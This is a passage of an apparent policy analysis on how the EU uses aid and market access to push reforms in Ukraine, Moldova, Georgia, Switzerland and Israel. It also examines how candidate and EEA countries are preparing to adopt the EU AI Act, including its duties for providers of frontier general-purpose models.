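Moldova has a smaller version, the Reform and Growth Facility, worth €1.9 billion from 2025 to 2027. The Western Balkans have one worth €6 billion from 2024 to 2027. Both pay out as governments complete reforms agreed in advance. A country can lose money before it starts the first reform. In 2025, the Commission cut Bosnia and Herzegovina's allocation by a tenth, about €108 million, because its authorities had not submitted their reform plan on time.

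Not all conditional aid concerns EU law. In November 2026, the EU released €3.7 billion in budget support to Ukraine under the Support Loan after the country met 12 conditions. *Ukraine secures €4.36b EU payment amid pressure of fifth wartime winter* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that these included taxing income earned through digital platforms and ending a VAT exemption for cheap imported parcels. Such measures bring in revenue, which a government at war needs anyway. Meeting all 12 conditions is therefore weaker evidence about Ukraine's willingness to adopt costly rules than two missed steps on company boards and energy markets.

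### Evidence from before candidate status

The EU also withheld money from Ukraine when it wasn't offering membership. In January 2018, a €600 million loan instalment lapsed because Ukraine had met only 17 of 21 conditions. One of the four unmet conditions was repealing its ban on wood exports, which Ukraine kept despite losing the money. The loss was a short-lived deterrent because the EU approved a new €1 billion loan programme later that year.

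The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, has been sceptical of what such aid achieves. In a 2021 special report on grand corruption in Ukraine (the abuse of high-level power for the benefit of a few), it found that the EU had run many projects but had no specific strategy against grand corruption, and that the results were insufficient. These findings are consistent with the case studies of state aid and technical standards.

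Morocco has an association agreement but no prospect of membership. In 2019, the Court of Auditors examined the money the EU had paid directly into the Moroccan treasury in return for reforms in health, social protection, justice and business development. It found that Morocco had met fewer than half of the targets by the end of 2018, and that the Commission had paid for some unmet targets. A government that gets paid either way has little reason to make an expensive change. These targets were mostly about public services, however, so Morocco's record doesn't show how it would have responded to an offer of market access in return for adopting EU product rules.

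### Separating trade access from membership and war

Ukraine and Moldova became candidates for EU membership four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave both governments a much larger incentive than access to the EU market. Aid conditions added to this incentive from 2024 in Ukraine and from 2025 in Moldova. The ninth instalment of Ukraine's aid alone was several times the annual export loss that economists expected from the end of the country's wartime trade scheme, even with the larger quotas of October 2025.

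Most of the official record cannot be used to separate these motives. The Commission began rating Ukraine and Moldova on its enlargement scales only in 2023, so there are no earlier grades for comparison. The plans used to track reform have also changed. In May 2025, Moldova adopted a programme for joining the EU as its main tool for monitoring reform, and Ukraine formally began drafting its own programme for adopting the acquis. Progress measured against these plans is progress towards accession, even where the same law also appears in an annex to the association agreement.

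Ukraine's percentages do cover both periods. They rose by 9 points in 2021, before candidate status, and by another 9 points in 2022, when Ukraine became a candidate mid-year. The equal rises don't rule out an effect of candidate status, because the war disrupted the government's work for most of 2022 and may have offset a stronger incentive. A change in the kinds of tasks completed could also have hidden an effect.

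A better test would compare fields within the same country. The association agreement offers Ukraine further market access for adopting EU rules in financial services, telecoms and procurement, but not in competition, energy or company law. The prospect of membership covers all of them. Suppose inspectors had checked what share of the EU acts due in each group Ukraine actually applied, and had found the following made-up results:

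| Fields | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an offer of market access | 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| Without such an offer | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

Factors that affected all fields alike, such as the prospect of membership, general aid and the war, would account for a rise of about 20 points. The 10-point gap in 2021 would be a first estimate of the effect of the market access offer on its own. The other 5 points would suggest that the offer worked better once there was also a prospect of membership, or that the EU had put more money into those fields.

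The estimate would be too high if the EU had offered access mainly in fields where reform was easy or where exporters already wanted reform. The exporters of machine parts that Langbein describes, for instance, had a reason to meet EU standards whatever the treaty offered. Researchers could reduce this problem by pairing fields where reform had similar costs and similar opponents. They would also need records of how the rules were applied, such as inspections and product withdrawals, because counting enacted laws would repeat the weakness of the government's own score.

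An offer that covers a single field gives a cleaner test. Ukraine has not yet joined the Single Euro Payments Area, which makes euro transfers between countries as easy as domestic ones. Powers reports that Ukraine must first pass legislation against money laundering. If Ukraine passed and enforced that law while similar rule-of-law reforms stayed blocked, the narrower reward would be the more likely explanation. The evidence would be weaker if the same law also released an instalment of aid or counted towards closing an accession chapter.

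Comparing Ukraine with Moldova can help isolate the effect of the war. Moldova has the same type of trade agreement and became an EU candidate on the same day, but Russia has not invaded it since. In 2025, the Commission gave both countries the same readiness ratings on the courts and corruption, so the invasion has not left Ukraine visibly behind Moldova on this coarse scale. But Moldova is only a partial control, because Russia has threatened its energy supply and interfered in its elections.

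Georgia offers the most useful contrast, because the prospect of membership receded while the trade agreement stayed in force. In November 2024, less than a year after Georgia became a candidate, its government announced that it would not pursue accession talks until 2028. A year later the Commission called Georgia a candidate in name only. Candidate status was not enough to keep political reform going, but the important question for trade conditionality is whether Georgian inspectors kept applying EU rules on food and industrial products after 2024. If they did, market access can sustain technical rules without much help from the promise of membership. It would be harder to interpret a halt in enforcement, because Georgia sells a much smaller share of its exports to the EU than Ukraine or Moldova does.

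## Cases in which the EU withheld or threatened to withdraw access

In the external incentives model, a threat to withhold access influences a government only if the government expects the EU to act on it. How far the EU went with Switzerland, Israel and Georgia depended heavily on who had to agree. Switzerland lost part of its access in 2021. Since September 2025, Israel has faced a formal proposal to suspend its tariff preferences. Georgia's exporters still had preferential access to the EU market in 2026, although by then the EU had frozen aid to the Georgian government, cut most political contacts with it and required Georgian officials to get visas.

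### Switzerland and medical devices

Under their mutual recognition agreement, the EU and Switzerland accept each other's certificates that a product meets safety rules. A Swiss pacemaker manufacturer could have its product assessed once and then sell it in both Zurich and Munich. According to the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), this recognition depended on equivalent regulations for medical devices. The two sides therefore have to update the agreement when EU law changes.

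Stricter EU rules on medical devices, adopted after a scandal over defective implants, began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had rewritten its own law to match. But the Commission had said several times that it would not amend agreements such as the one on mutual recognition until Switzerland signed an institutional framework agreement, according to Casus Consulting's *Swexit update Switzerland is a third country for medical devices*. This proposed general treaty covered how Switzerland would keep up with EU law and how the two sides would settle disputes. SweCham (2021) listed the sticking points as wage protection, state aid and the right of EU citizens working in Switzerland to claim welfare benefits. On the day the new rules took effect, the Swiss government ended the talks, and the Commission confirmed that mutual recognition no longer covered devices under the new regulation.

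So Switzerland lost access in a field where it had adopted the EU's rules, because of a dispute about something else. This made the EU's threats to withdraw access more credible, but it also gave countries less reason to trust that adopting the EU's rules would secure their access.

The device chapter lapsed because the EU and Switzerland did not agree on an update, so no vote to suspend it was needed. The EU had offered a limited amendment with a transitional period that March, according to *EU-Switzerland*, a trade-press report on the lapse, but the two sides could not agree on it. Diagnostic tests used on blood and tissue samples lost recognition in the same way a year later, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission*.

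Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative in the EU to take on duties such as product liability, and relabel their products with the representative's details. The EU no longer accepted certificates from Swiss testing bodies. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated an initial cost of CHF 114 million and CHF 75 million a year after that, or about 2 percent and 1.4 percent of exports. The association later put the cost at CHF 300 million a year, according to The Swiss Times' *Swiss Trade Barriers Costing Millions*. The later figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Switzerland had meanwhile introduced its own import hurdles. Swiss Medtech also wanted a new agreement, so it had no reason to underestimate the cost.

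The EU had much less to lose than Switzerland. *EU-Switzerland* reports that the EU bought 46 percent of Switzerland's device exports and supplied 54 percent of its device imports, while Switzerland supplied 10 percent of the EU's device imports and bought 5 percent of its device exports.

Swiss patients were at risk too. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Swiss Health Providers Turn Heat On Federal Council* reports that a group of health providers and patient organisations warned that Switzerland could lose 12 percent of its medical devices. The group made this forecast to put pressure on the government, and Switzerland reduced the risk by continuing to recognise EU certificates even though the EU did not do the same for Swiss ones.

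The lapse also weakened safety supervision. The EU excluded Switzerland from its joint market surveillance and cut off the Swiss regulator's access to the European device database, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*. The same penalty in an AI agreement would stop incident reports from reaching a regulator that still had the same models on its market.

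Switzerland eventually resumed negotiations. The Council approved the signing of a broad package of agreements in February 2026, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026), and the two sides had signed it by 12 March. MedTech Europe's *European and Swiss medtech industry welcomes EU–Switzerland agreement package* (2026) reports that the updated recognition agreement would let devices certified on either side enter both markets without a second procedure. In return, Switzerland accepts much of what it refused in 2021, including a duty to keep up with EU law in the areas covered and arbitration in which the EU's Court of Justice interprets that law. The Swiss parliament must approve the package before it takes effect, and voters can demand a referendum.

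The pressure may have helped, but it took nearly five years, and medical devices were only one part of it. Switzerland also wanted an electricity agreement and full access to EU research funding. The EU also made concessions, including safeguards for Swiss wages, so the package differs from the 2021 text.

### Georgia

The dispute with Georgia began in the spring of 2024, when the ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a law on "foreign influence" that put new controls on organisations funded from abroad. The heads of the EU's governments declared that June that Georgia's course had brought its accession process to a de facto halt. Protests followed the government's decision that November to put off accession talks, and the police violently suppressed them. The EU responded in several steps:

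- In July 2024, the EU ambassador announced a freeze on €30 million of military aid for that year and said that money meant for the government would go to civil society and the media, 1lurer (2024) reported.
- The EU suspended political dialogue and for a year held no meetings under the association agreement, according to a complaint by Georgia's foreign ministry in Caucasus Watch's *EU Commission on Georgia*.
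- In January 2025, the Council partly suspended an agreement on easier visas, which allowed member states to require visas from Georgians with diplomatic, service and official passports.
- In November 2025, the EU ended Georgia's part in regional programmes on security and organised crime, according to a letter described in InterPressNews' *European Commission makes its first comment regarding Paweł Herczyński’s letter*.
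- In March 2026, the Commission made visas compulsory across the EU for the same passport holders.

The list does not include trade. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Georgia* (2026), a resolution adopted that June, notes that the free trade area still gives Georgian businesses preferential access. A year earlier, Parliament had asked the EU to review the agreement. Foreign ministers are due to discuss new measures in January 2027, according to Euronews' *EU to discuss new measures against Georgia in January, Kallas says* (2026).

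The visa measure shows how slowly even a limited withdrawal can proceed. The Commission first warned Georgia on 6 December 2024 that it might act. It sent a formal letter the following July, judged the reply inadequate and reported further breaches in December 2025. A revised suspension procedure then took effect, with grounds that include serious human rights violations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/496* (2026) followed on 6 March 2026, fifteen months after the first warning. A committee of member state representatives had to approve the measure, but no single government could veto it.

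The regulation lasts twelve months and covers only official passports, because the Commission wanted to spare the general population. If the problems persist, the Commission can extend the suspension by 24 months and widen it to all Georgians. Euronews' *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026) reported that the Commission was preparing the extension in December 2026, and described the restrictions as applying to officials.

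Georgia's government did not give way. In reply to the Commission's demands in 2025, it said it preferred stability to visa-free travel, Caucasian Knot (2026) reported. The government passed further restrictive laws, and Georgia's alignment with EU foreign policy positions fell from 53 to 40 percent. In November 2026, the Commission found that Georgia had implemented almost none of the previous visa report's recommendations and had "backtracked further", according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). The economy grew by 7.5 percent, so the lost benefits had not caused a visible downturn.

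The EU had redirected its aid from the government to independent groups, but the government then gave itself the power to block that aid. Under amendments in force since March 2026, anyone who accepts a foreign grant without official permission risks up to six years in prison.

But the Georgian Ministry of Foreign Affairs has insisted that Georgia remains committed to the association agreement and its free trade area. This position makes sense for a government that expects to keep the trade benefits even if it refuses the political conditions. It has become harder to tell whether Georgian inspectors still apply EU product rules, because the Commission's 2026 report makes no recommendations on policy areas beyond the "fundamentals", such as courts and elections. Cutting off meetings under the agreement also deprived the EU of one of its sources of information on technical rules.

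### Israel

Israel's association agreement, in force since 2000, makes respect for human rights an essential element in its Article 2, much as Ukraine's does. In May 2025, during the war in Gaza, the Netherlands asked for a review of whether Israel was complying, and 17 of the 27 member states backed the request. In June, the EU's diplomatic service reported indications of a breach.

The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, then drew up a list of possible responses. Before ministers discussed the list in July, she announced an understanding with Israel on more aid deliveries and open crossings into Gaza. The understanding is the best evidence that the threat had some effect, although the effect did not last. UN-backed food experts confirmed famine in Gaza City in August, and the EU concluded that Israel had not done enough.

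On 17 September 2025, the Commission proposed suspending the trade concessions in the EU's association agreement with Israel. Israeli goods would still have entered the EU, but about 37 percent of them by value would have faced normal tariffs. The Commission estimated the duties at €227 million a year, which is about 1.4 percent of Israel's nearly €16 billion in exports to the EU and far less than 0.1 percent of its national income. The suspension would have hurt some exporters, especially of fruit and other farm products, but it would have put little economic pressure on the government.

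The proposal needed a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany and Italy, which withheld their support in the autumn of 2025, together have about 32 percent of the population. If Czechia and Hungary joined them, with a little over 2 percent each, the four would have about 36 percent, and the proposal would fail even if the other 23 governments voted for it.

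After the United States brokered a ceasefire in October 2025, ministers kept the proposal open but did not adopt it. *EU foreign ministers fail to agree sanctions against Israel over Gaza genocide* (Murray, 2026) reports that they again failed to agree on measures on 15 June 2026, though they were to ask the Commission for ideas on ending trade with the occupied territories. In September, European Council president António Costa called agreement on trade sanctions "difficult" (*Israel sanctions 'difficult' says European Council president*, NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

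Reluctance among member states was probably a bigger obstacle to suspending the EU's agreement with Israel than legal doubt. The Express Tribune's *Leaked EU legal opinion says bloc can suspend trade deal with Israel* (2026) describes a 2017 memo that found the EU could suspend all or part of the agreement over violations of international law. The Irish Times' *Brussels blame game masks member states’ role in Gaza inaction* (June 2026) reports that a coalition of hesitant governments had repeatedly derailed attempts to penalise Israel.

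In November 2026, organisers of a citizens' initiative demanded full suspension of the EU's trade deal with Israel, submitting 1,117,104 validated signatures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026). The Commission has six months to respond, but it doesn't have to propose anything, and the signatures don't change the votes needed in the Council.

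### Who has to agree

The EU acted most readily where inaction was enough, or where the Commission could decide with limited help from the member states.

| Measure | Agreement needed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending recognition of Swiss medical devices | None; recognition lapsed without a joint update | Lapsed in May 2021 |
| Visas for Georgian officials | Commission, with a committee of member states | In force since March 2026 |
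| Normal tariffs on Israeli goods | Qualified majority in the Council | Proposed in September 2025, not adopted |
| EU-wide visa bans and asset freezes on Georgian leaders | All 27 member states | Not adopted; Hungary and Slovakia had blocked them |

The Israeli proposal also casts doubt on a common explanation for why Georgia has kept its trade preferences. *EU- Georgia Association Agreement and Visa Liberalization Under Question* (Bujiashvili and Baranec, August 2025) argued that suspending parts of the free trade area would require unanimity. A few weeks later, the Commission treated Israel's tariff concessions as ordinary trade policy, which the Council decides by qualified majority. Suspending a whole association agreement does require unanimity, but imposing tariffs on Georgian wine probably would not. If so, no single government could block the suspension of Georgia's preferences,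 and the EU has not tried to build a majority for it.

### Who bears the cost

David Bujiashvili, a Georgian diplomat, and Tomáš Baranec, a Slovak researcher, make the main case against going further, arguing that the collective measures available to the EU would hurt ordinary Georgians more than the ruling party or the businesses close to it. More than 500,000 Georgians have used visa-free travel since 2017, and money sent home from the EU rose from about $414 million that year to $1.4 billion in 2024. Some of that growth would have come from emigration anyway, but many families rely on relatives who work informally in the EU during visa-free stays. Losing the EU market could also make Georgian firms more dependent on Russia and China.

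Paweł Herczyński, the EU ambassador in Tbilisi, said that most member states opposed ending visa-free travel for Georgians because they did not want ordinary people to suffer for their government's decisions (JAMnews, *EU envoy to Georgia*).

Critics reply that each warning the EU fails to act on makes a government more confident that it can keep its access without complying. Georgia received such warnings for fifteen months before its officials lost visa-free travel across the EU, and its exporters have lost no access. The European Parliament called the EU's response "inadequate and belated". Li Andersson, a Finnish member of that parliament, argues in *EU & Israel* (2026) that rulings by the International Court of Justice changed neither Israel's conduct nor EU policy.

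The critics are right about credibility, but even a credible threat might have failed in Georgia. Repealing the repressive laws and releasing opponents could make Georgian Dream lose power, which it values more than tariff-free wine or easy travel. Hardship also puts pressure on a government only if people can punish the government for it, and most Georgian opposition leaders now face charges, are in prison or live abroad. Swiss device makers and patient groups, by contrast, could lobby openly for a deal. Withdrawing economic access is therefore more likely to work against a government that answers to the people who lose from it.

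Sanctions on individual leaders would largely spare the public while still penalizing the government to some degree, but they are the measure that requires unanimity. The June resolution urged Hungary's incoming government to lift its predecessor's veto, which would have left Slovakia as the only known opponent.

### Threats that worked leave little trace

If a government drops a bill after a private warning from the EU, the EU has no reason to suspend access and newspapers have little to report. Cases of open withdrawal therefore over-represent failed threats. Researchers can't estimate how often threats work from three well-known disputes. They would need a list of warnings, including private ones, and a record of whether reforms followed each one.

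The disputes also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the voting rules. Switzerland is a rich democracy arguing over institutions, Georgia's rulers fear losing power, and Israel was at war and had American support. The EU may find it easier to be strict about certificates than about an ally's conduct in a war, whatever the voting rules.

None of the three faced these measures for failing to adopt or apply a technical rule, which would be the usual kind of breach of an AI safety agreement. Ukraine's wood export ban is closer to that kind of breach, but the EU enlarged Ukraine's tariff quotas in 2025 without first settling the dispute over the ban.

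## Which AI rules associated countries are copying

Ukraine's association agreement does not list the AI Act among the laws Ukraine must adopt, and the EU offers no extra market access for copying it. Ukraine and several other EU neighbours have started work on copying it anyway, because they want to join the EU and new member states must apply the Act from the day they join.

Until then, candidates have to prepare for a regulation that does not yet bind them. The EU has published no guidance on how to do this, as Krivokapić and Muftić (2026) point out in *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, a paper for the digital rights organisation SHARE Foundation. The EU designed its accession process when most of its law came as directives, but most of its newer digital laws are regulations.

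Ukraine's roaming deal with the EU shows that a candidate country can enact EU regulations before it joins. But the deal was negotiated for only a few telecoms acts, and nobody has negotiated a similar one for the AI Act.

### Who enforces the AI Act

Krivokapić and Muftić sort the EU's digital laws by who enforces them. National authorities enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and an EU board keeps their interpretations consistent. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, almost alone. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models.

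Which authority enforces a rule in the AI Act depends on the rule's subject, regardless of where a company is based. French authorities will be able to act against hiring software that breaks the high-risk rules in France. But they cannot fine Mistral, a French developer, for failing to test its models properly, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models.

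Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidate countries to build the national half of this system and not to duplicate the Commission's half, which would take effect there on accession. There are good reasons for this advice. A small country would struggle to hire people who can test a frontier model, and it might have little leverage over a developer in California. If it joined the EU three years later, the Commission would take over the job.

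However, a government that follows this advice will have no one supervising frontier models on its behalf until it joins. How long that lasts depends on the country, and the recommendations differ accordingly:

- Montenegro and Albania, which are closest to membership, should pass "stand-by" laws that take effect on the day they join.
- Ukraine and Moldova should copy the most urgent parts now, because stand-by laws alone could leave sensitive fields unregulated. The fields that Krivokapić and Muftić name are online platforms, disinformation, foreign interference, elections and the media.
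- Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo may need temporary laws, since waiting for accession could leave a gap of ten years.

The advice to Ukraine and Moldova does not list frontier AI among the urgent fields. For Serbia, the two recommendations are in tension. If a ten-year gap is too long for other digital rules, it also seems too long for rules on the most capable models, but filling it would mean doing some of the Commission's job.

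The frontier duties therefore look like the part of the Act that candidates are most likely to leave out. Ukraine's earlier adoption was selective because manufacturers or subsidised firms blocked rules that threatened them, but a government could skip the frontier duties in good faith, on expert advice and without any lobbying.

There is also an argument for the opposite prediction. None of these countries has a large frontier developer that would object, so a parliament can copy the duties into law with almost no difficulty. If it works through the Act chapter by chapter, it may include them simply because they are there. The law would then contain duties that no office could enforce.

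### Three ways to copy Article 55

Krivokapić and Muftić distinguish three ways of bringing EU rules into national law: copying the text word for word, restating its substance in the country's own legal language, and referring to the EU act. Each would produce a different result for Article 55, which contains the four main frontier duties.

If Moldova copied the article word for word, a developer would have to assess systemic risks "at Union level", meaning risks to a union Moldova has not joined. It would also have to report incidents to the AI Office in Brussels and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Moldova could name its own authority as one of these recipients, so incident reporting is probably the easiest of the four duties to copy usefully.

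If Moldova restated the article, it could require developers to assess risks to Moldova and report to a Moldovan regulator. The text would make sense, but the regulator would need to judge whether a developer had tested its model well enough. The voluntary Code of Practice would help, but its signatories made their commitments to the Commission.

A reference would take the least work. Moldovan law could apply its rules to any model the Commission classes as posing systemic risk, so Moldova wouldn't have to classify models itself. The law would also adjust automatically if the Commission raised the computing threshold. But Parliament would be letting a foreign body decide whom its law covers, and Krivokapić and Muftić describe this method as rare and hard to use, partly because of national constitutions.

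### Ukraine's law and its missing regulator

Ukraine originally planned to adopt EU AI rules gradually. The government's June 2024 white paper called for voluntary codes and guidance first, then EU rules and a supervisory body before accession, according to *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. According to its *AI regulation* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation still planned to encourage self-regulation until 2027 and write EU standards into law by 2030. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko attribute this caution partly to the EU's own uncertainty, since it was revising the AI Act at the time.

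Accession talks then brought the date forward. In March 2026, the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for every group of negotiating chapters, including aligning its AI law with the EU's. A national programme adopted in April provides for a separate law on AI, and by mid-June a working group of more than 100 people had held its first meeting, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The timing suggests that the prospect of membership drove the change, because the terms of market access for AI products had stayed the same.

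Plans for 2026 to 2028 from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation show which parts of the Act it is preparing for. An earlier draft is available in English as *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*. The Cabinet has not signed the published version of the later draft, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026). The two drafts set the same deadline for the law but differ on many of the measures needed to make it work.

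| Measure | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Send an AI bill to the Cabinet | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Send the Cabinet a bill creating a digital regulator | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Adopt at least ten national standards based on European ones | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Develop a "national AI safety system" | December 2028 | Dropped; a cybersecurity standard for AI systems is due in December 2027 |
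| Approve a risk classification for AI systems | Not included | December 2028 |

Under the later draft, the bill for a regulator would come 18 months after the AI bill, and parliament would still have to pass it. If the AI law passed quickly, Ukraine could have AI rules before it had the regulator meant to enforce them. The AI law could name a temporary supervisor, but *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes existing oversight as split among several public bodies.

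The planned regulator would also cover only part of the Act. The ministry wants it to be a market surveillance authority, the role the Act gives to national authorities. Neither draft includes measures for supervising providers of general-purpose models or hiring people to evaluate them. The standards cover quality management and risk assessment, which mainly matter for high-risk systems. This fits the prediction that candidate countries will leave the Commission's role under the Act unfilled.

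The evidence about the text of the law is weaker. Both drafts describe the AI bill in a single line that mentions neither frontier models nor banned uses, so that line is little evidence of whether the bill covers frontier models.

A Ukrainian draft law of May 2026, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»*, covers general-purpose models as well as AI systems and provides for supervision of both. But it appeared before the working group had settled the concept and structure of a bill, and there is no evidence that the government has adopted it. Covering general-purpose models is also a much smaller step than requiring their developers to test for dangerous capabilities. Still, the draft suggests that Ukrainian lawmakers may well copy the EU AI Act's chapter on these models, and that the lack of a supervisor is the more serious problem.

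The "national AI safety system" in the earlier draft was less of a step towards frontier supervision than its name suggests. It called for security requirements for AI infrastructure and a method for quantifying risk. The cybersecurity standard that replaced it may cover some of the same ground, such as protecting a model against theft, but it would not require a developer to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

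The new risk classification is partly a response to the war. The later draft requires the classification to take martial law into account and include separate provisions for defence and security systems, and it lists the defence ministry first among those responsible. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Ukraine's rules may end up broader than the EU's in this respect.

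### What the law would cost Ukraine

Economic arguments in Ukraine have focused on high-risk systems. Stanislav Yukhymenko, a researcher at a Kyiv economic institute, estimates that compliance will cost businesses tens of millions of euros over three to five years if 10 to 15 percent of Ukrainian AI companies develop high-risk products (European Pravda, *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?*, 2026). Ukraine has a little over 240 AI companies, so that share would be about 24 to 36 firms. If the total cost were €30 million, for example, each firm would spend around €1 million.

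That is a lot for an industry worth about $420 million in 2025. But the estimate covers the cost of meeting the AI Act, which firms that sell high-risk products in the EU will have to pay whatever Ukraine's parliament does. A Ukrainian law would add costs mainly for firms that sell only at home. It would also mean paying for a regulator, which Yukhymenko's figure leaves out.

The dev.ua article *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* reports that the ministry argues the law would help Ukrainian developers "confidently enter international markets". The law would give them practice with EU-style rules, but their AI products would still need the same checks in the EU because the EU has not agreed to accept Ukrainian assessments.

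Yukhymenko also sees the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules as a chance for Ukraine to take its time. That is reasonable for a start-up making medical software, but the postponement doesn't justify delaying the frontier duties, which the EU did not postpone and which would cost Ukrainian start-ups almost nothing.

Ukraine is unlikely to train a frontier model on its own public computers in the next few years. Under its strategy, the government aims to raise computing power from 0.1 to 50 petaflops by 2030, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*. At 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 operations a second, a system running at full speed would take 2 × 10^8 seconds, or more than six years, to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

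In Ukraine, frontier duties would apply almost entirely to foreign models, but the country's preparations so far have involved domestic companies. By June 2026, a testing programme had received 90 applications and approved 15 products, and 14 technology companies, including Grammarly and SoftServe, had formed a group for the ethical use of AI. These efforts may help Ukrainian firms comply with the high-risk rules, but they give the ministry no practice in questioning OpenAI or Google about a dangerous model.

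The ministry announced on its website in October 2025 that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Only member states have full seats, so Ukraine cannot vote, but its officials may learn from the EU's regulators. In the same year, an EU-funded programme began helping the ministry adapt Ukrainian law to the Act, and more than 150 people attended its opening workshop.

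### Moldova, Kosovo and the Western Balkans

Moldova is at an earlier stage and has no AI law. *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence* (Ciobanu, 2026) reports that the concept for its 2026 to 2030 national AI programme, which is meant to set out how Moldova will adopt EU rules on AI, was still in preparation. In April 2026, the government set up an inter-ministerial group to coordinate the work, and one of its main tasks is to choose a national AI authority.

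Moldova's timetable is tight because it aims to finish most of its legislation and set up most of the necessary institutions between 2025 and 2027, and most of that period will have passed before the main law exists. Ciobanu's list of coming changes covers banned uses, high-risk systems, impact assessments, fines and citizens' rights to explanations, but not duties for frontier developers. The list comes from an explainer for the public, which is weak evidence of what the government intends, but it suggests that people in Moldova mostly discuss the Act as a set of rules about uses of AI, which is how its best-known chapters read.

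In Kosovo, an official document places general-purpose AI in the last group of rules to adopt. Kosovo's Office of the Prime Minister's *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment* (2026), which two consultants wrote with German funding, found no AI law, no national strategy and no authority responsible for AI. It divides the Act into three tiers:

1. The foundations come first. They include definitions, banned practices, governance and the bodies that certify products.
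2. Obligations for high-risk systems, registration and monitoring after sale follow.
3. Transparency rules, general-purpose models, standards and codes of conduct come last.

The consultants reason that the third tier refines the framework and depends on the other two. This is partly true, since a transparency rule needs someone to enforce it, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models. The EU put its duties for these models ahead of most of its high-risk rules, and those duties don't depend on the bodies that certify high-risk products. The EU could choose this order because the Commission already had an AI Office. Kosovo would have to build an equivalent from nothing, so its order reflects a shortage of staff and money more than any dependence between the chapters.

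The ranking also fits poorly with how people in Kosovo use AI, because officials already use products that depend on the models the country plans to regulate last. In a survey of 77 people, 26 (33.8 percent) reported some current use of AI in institutional work. The consultants think this was mostly individual staff using commercial or general-purpose tools, such as text generators.

For now, Kosovo relies mainly on its data protection law, which follows the GDPR. The Information and Privacy Agency can act if an AI system collects personal data unlawfully or makes an important decision about someone without safeguards. It has no similar power over a model that helps an attacker write malicious software if no personal data are involved. Kosovo's cybersecurity and criminal laws could apply to the attack itself, but neither requires the developer to test the model in advance.

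*Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* (Bojadzievska, Cabacenco and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Albania, Moldova, North Macedonia and Ukraine. All four had made important progress in aligning with the GDPR, but alignment with the AI Act was "only at an early stage". The study was about elections, so it did not examine the frontier duties separately. Its finding on data protection is still useful because the GDPR is the clearest case of an EU digital regulation that leaves enforcement to national authorities. Each country could set up its own data protection regulator and start work before accession. The GDPR is also older, which may account for much of the difference.

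Krivokapić and Muftić suggest bringing the Western Balkan countries into the system before they join the EU. The EU would sign a separate agreement with each country, extending its existing association agreement to digital rules, including those on AI. Each country would first have to align its law with the EU's and then keep it up to date, and the EU could suspend the benefits if the country fell behind. The proposal is modelled on the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate roaming agreements with the region. Krivokapić and Muftić do not specify whether the Commission would supervise model providers on these countries' behalf, which is the task the countries would find hardest to do alone.

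### Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland

The EEA states have much less freedom to choose which chapters of a regulation to adopt once the EEA Joint Committee, where they and the EU decide together, has added it to the EEA agreement. Only the committee can adapt the text. Norway's government published a draft AI law for consultation in June 2025, when the AI Act was not yet part of the agreement. The draft would make the Act itself Norwegian law, including its chapter on general-purpose models, and give the communications regulator, Nkom, the main coordinating role.

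Nkom can do the work of a national authority, but the Commission's tasks must also be assigned. The Commission normally has no direct power over companies in the three EEA states, so EEA decisions usually give those tasks to the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The Joint Committee must decide how this applies to frontier developers, most of which are headquartered in the United States or China.

Financial supervision offers a precedent. Since 2016, the EFTA Surveillance Authority has been able to issue binding decisions to financial firms in the three states, based on drafts from the EU's supervisory agencies. A similar arrangement for AI would let the Commission's experts examine a model once and the EFTA authority give the result legal force in Norway. The arrangement works because the three states already accept a common supervisor and a common court, which Ukraine and Moldova lack.

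In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and did not propose to copy the EU's AI Act as a whole. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The government planned to change Swiss law where the convention required it, mostly sector by sector, and asked for a draft bill by the end of 2026.

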